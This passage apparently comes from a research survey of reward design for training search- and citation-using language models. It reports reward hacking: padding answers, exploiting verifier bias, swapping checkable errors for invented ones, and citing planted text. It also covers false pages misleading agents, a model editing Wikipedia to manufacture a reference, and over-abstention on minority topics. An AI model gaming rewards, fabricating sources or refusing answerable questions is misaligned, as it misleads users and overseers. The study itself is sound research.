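Search-R1's model searched more often as training went on, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. Reducing the reward each time the model searches could limit this, but *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which trains a model to search with images and text, found that such a penalty can make a model "tool-shy", or reluctant to search even when a question requires it.

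*SAAS* (2026) uses attempts with search switched on and off to set the search penalty for each question. On questions that need no search, it penalizes every search by a fixed amount. On the others, it penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number used in any correct attempt. If correct attempts used two, three and five searches, their penalties would be zero, one and three units.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and stop searching too early. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to assess what its search has not yet found, and rewards assessments that lead to better results. With the full method, the model made more than twice as many different searches as with self-assessment without these rewards.

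Penalising unnecessary searches also has a drawback for readers. If a model can give an obscure date correctly without searching, the developer would count a search as unnecessary. But without a search, the model has no page to cite, and a reader who doubts the date has to find one.

### Rewarding citations

Training a model to find correct answers doesn't teach it to cite the right pages. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave models five passages and asked for an answer with a citation after each sentence. They then copied four words from the model's sentence into a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, a model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

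On the three Wikipedia-based question sets, the original model followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims, and Search-R1 did so for 13% to 14%. Two similar search-trained models did no better. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more. The models also could not run their own searches.

A natural way to train models to show their sources is to reward citations directly. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) breaks each training question into the separate facts needed to answer it. A judge model then checks whether the response names the people or things involved, whether the cited pages support each fact, and whether the facts connect to the final answer. A correct answer gets a reward of 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how many facts pass, while a wrong answer gets nothing regardless of its citations.

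Their larger model's score on BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, rose from 20.5% to 24.8% after this training, but fell from 20.5% to 18.9% after training that rewarded only the answer. These scores measure correct answers, so they don't show how many of the citations a person would confirm on checking them.

Whether a judge catches a fabrication depends largely on how it defines support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a judge rate each statement as fully, partially or not supported by the cited excerpt. The judge's instructions allow the top rating if most of the information comes from the excerpt, so a long sentence with one invented date might still receive it.

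*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a published author cited in a given passage. It rewards the model only for picking that paper, so training doesn't require judging whether a paper supports the passage. Published papers provide a large set of answers that nobody has to write, though some of their citations will be wrong and another paper might support the passage equally well.

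### One score for the whole answer

Researchers can also use documents to train a model that later answers from memory. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) call their version a binary retrieval-augmented reward.

Their training questions came from real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each question, the team searched Google in advance using the recorded answer and stored up to ten web pages. During training, the model writes a new answer without seeing these pages. A program picks the eight most relevant excerpts, and a larger model, the verifier, compares them with the whole answer. The answer scores 0 if the verifier finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

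The main alternative is to split the answer into claims, check each one and reward the share that the documents support. A model can raise this score by padding the answer. If the documents support eight of ten claims, the answer scores 80%, and adding ten obvious truths raises that to 90% without correcting anything. Under the binary reward, the padded answer still scores 0. The model has to remove or correct both errors to score 1, and extra statements can only increase the risk of scoring 0.

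The binary reward therefore has the opposite weakness, favouring very short answers. Chen's team found that the model shortened its answers too much when the penalty for drifting from its original behaviour was too weak. A stronger penalty prevented this.

The table compares the two rewards. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge rates answers to general requests. The last column gives the average score on ten tests, including AlpacaEval, that cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions.

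| Model and reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Claim by claim | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Claim by claim | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

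In biographies by the 8B model, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the lost claims were false. Other skills held up well, partly because the team stopped training if the score on any of the ten tests fell by more than 10%.

Changing only part of the method did not work as well. When the team rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the model added correct but less relevant statements. When they used a verifier score from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

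### Why the model began to abstain

After training with the binary reward, the 8B model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The test instructions told both this model and the original to say "I don't know" when unsure, but the original seldom did. The trained model still attempted the questions it knew better, so its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the team made it answer everything, it was right about as often as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

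The reward has no separate term for abstaining, but "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. In the earlier example of two correct answers, one abstention and five errors, the abstention's advantage is 1.29, compared with 0.44 under a ternary reward.

By the break-even argument, a model trained this way should always abstain, because answering can never earn more. The anchor keeps it answering. Chen and colleagues explain that the smallest change in behaviour that earns a high reward is to keep the correct answers and replace the wrong ones. How cautious the model becomes therefore depends partly on the strength of the anchor, which is not directly tied to the harm an error does.

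### Attempts to repeat the results

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the binary reward as a comparison for its own method and found much less benefit. On average across five tests of long answers, the reward lowered Qwen3 4B's score from 60.6 to 59.7 and raised Qwen3 8B's only from 65.6 to 65.8. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 61.5 to 68.1, but claim-by-claim scoring raised it almost as much, to 68.0.

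Luo's team used a measure that also counts how many correct claims an answer contains, which penalises short answers, but that doesn't seem enough to explain why their result differs from Chen's. Chen's team reported a change from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6. If a full biography should have 20 correct claims, that change would raise a score of this kind from about 35 to 51. Luo's team measured almost no change on biographies for the same model, from 39.9 to 40.1. Their training may have differed from Chen's in some important way, or the original gain may depend on details that are hard to reproduce.

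Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five other methods for training models to be factual. None was significantly better than the untrained model on a common set of tests. They did not test the binary reward, but they found the padding it is meant to prevent. One method rewarded supported claims regardless of relevance, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, though they ran that method for only a tenth of its published training. They also found that changing the judge or the source of evidence affected the scores more than any of the methods did.

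### When no document mentions the answer

The binary reward penalises an answer only for contradicting the documents. The verifier's instructions explicitly give a score of 1 to a non-contradicting answer even if it has information that is not in the documents. If the stored pages about a small town don't include the name of its market hall's architect, an invented name scores the same as the real one.

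A model might therefore learn to replace errors that a web page can expose with errors about things no page mentions, such as a letter in an archive box. This is an inference from the definition, and Chen's team did not test it. Their results are some evidence against a general shift of this kind. The tests of long answers, unlike training, counted a claim as wrong unless the retrieved text supported it, and the share of wrong claims still fell by more than a third. But those tests used subjects with pages to retrieve. The team also discarded training questions with fewer than three pages, because that is often too little evidence to verify an answer. This probably excluded many niche subjects.

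Rewarding only supported claims creates the opposite problem, because a model gets no reward for stating a true fact that is recorded only on paper. The table compares the three kinds of reward.

| Answer | Match with a known answer | Share of claims supported | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and a page confirms it | Rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Wrong, and a page contradicts it | No reward | No reward | No reward |
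| Invented, and no page mentions it | No reward, if somebody has found the true answer | No reward | Rewarded |
| Correct, but recorded only on paper | Rewarded, if somebody has found the true answer | No reward | Rewarded |
| "I don't know" | No reward | No reward | Rewarded |

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats claims that the documents neither support nor refute as a third category. A developer could give such claims their own score in training, but the invented architect and the real one would get the same score, because a verifier with only the web pages can't tell them apart. The best score depends on how often such claims are true. If the model is guessing birthdays, only about one in 365 guesses will be right, so a penalty makes sense.

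A missing document also causes trouble when the model does the searching. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) notes that a search tool returns something even when its index doesn't contain the answer. It proposes a tool that can instead report that it has no answer. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it works with commercial models. It will help only if the tool can recognise that the answer is missing and the model doesn't then answer anyway.

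Rewarding models for citations may teach them to prefer free pages that state facts near the top, even when a specialist source is better. In *Chaining the Evidence*, the tool for opening a page returns only its first 10,000 characters, and the judge is given only text that the model's tools have returned. The model can search within a page for a keyword, but it can't earn the citation reward for a paywalled article it can't open. Nobody appears to have measured this effect.

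### When the document is false

GopherCite passed its search results to the model without checking whether the sources were reliable, and current agents are still easily misled. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one plausible false article at the top of the search results. The accuracy of six leading models fell sharply, even though they could also reach truthful articles. They did little extra searching. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that a single conflicting document could mislead research agents, sometimes after they had retrieved the evidence that disproved it. Stronger verification recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

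These experiments tested models that had finished training, but false pages could do more lasting harm during training. With the binary reward, one false page is enough to give a correct answer a score of 0. If the stored pages had included Zhemao's hoax about the silver mine at Kashin, an answer that correctly said the mine never existed would have scored 0, and one that repeated the hoax would have scored 1. Rewards for supported claims have the same weakness.

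AI-written pages take little work to produce. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) studied how they spread through search results. It used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to write 20 articles for each of 1,000 search queries, twice the number of real pages collected for comparison. In 2021, Nakano's team suggested that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create its own reference, and that training would reinforce this if it ever happened by chance. Their model, WebGPT, could not do this because it could only search and follow links.

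### Combining search with abstention

Training a model to search mainly increases its correct answers, whereas a model trained to abstain mainly makes fewer errors. Search-R1 and TruthRL, the best-known method with a ternary reward, both trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B but tested them on different questions. Search-R1's model answered 43.1% of its questions correctly and had no incentive to abstain, so most of its other answers were probably wrong. TruthRL's model, when given documents, answered 37.6% correctly and only 14.6% incorrectly.

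Search training also costs more. *Chaining the Evidence* used 2,234 questions, with eight attempts at each and three passes through the set. That makes about 54,000 attempts, each of which could involve several searches. The trained model also has to search whenever a user asks something it doesn't know. Abstention training needs no search engine, and the model costs no more to run afterwards. But a model that searches can give readers a page to check, which they would have to find themselves if it abstained.

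Both usually need an answer key for training, but a searching model also needs access to the relevant record every time it answers. If the only record is an unscanned letter in a box, the most useful thing the model can do is search, find nothing and say so. Search-R1's reward discourages this, because "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong guess, while a guess might be right and score higher.

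*To Answer or to Abstain* combines the two kinds of training. It first estimates p, the model's chance of answering each training question correctly. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention

reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that the paper calls "courage". A further adjustment lowers this reward when the model abstains more often than expected. With γ at 0.2, abstaining pays only when p is below about 25%. With γ at 1, it pays below 50%.

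The researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions that required several searches of Wikipedia. The table shows the results for models that had first learned from examples of good searches.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Adjusted to the question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Adjusted to the question, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |
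| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| Adjusted to the question, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

With γ at 0.2, the model's wrong answers fell by 15.7 points and its correct answers by only 2.3. The fixed reward of 0.4 did about as well as the adjusted reward at a similar level of caution. Adjusting the reward mattered much more without the initial examples, when a fixed reward of only 0.05 made the model abstain on 99.9% of questions.

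The method also gives a larger reward for abstaining on subjects where the model performs less well. The researchers warn that the model might therefore refuse more questions about minority cultures and less widely used languages. A model trained this way on Wikipedia could learn to decline such questions even when a specialist database would have the answer.
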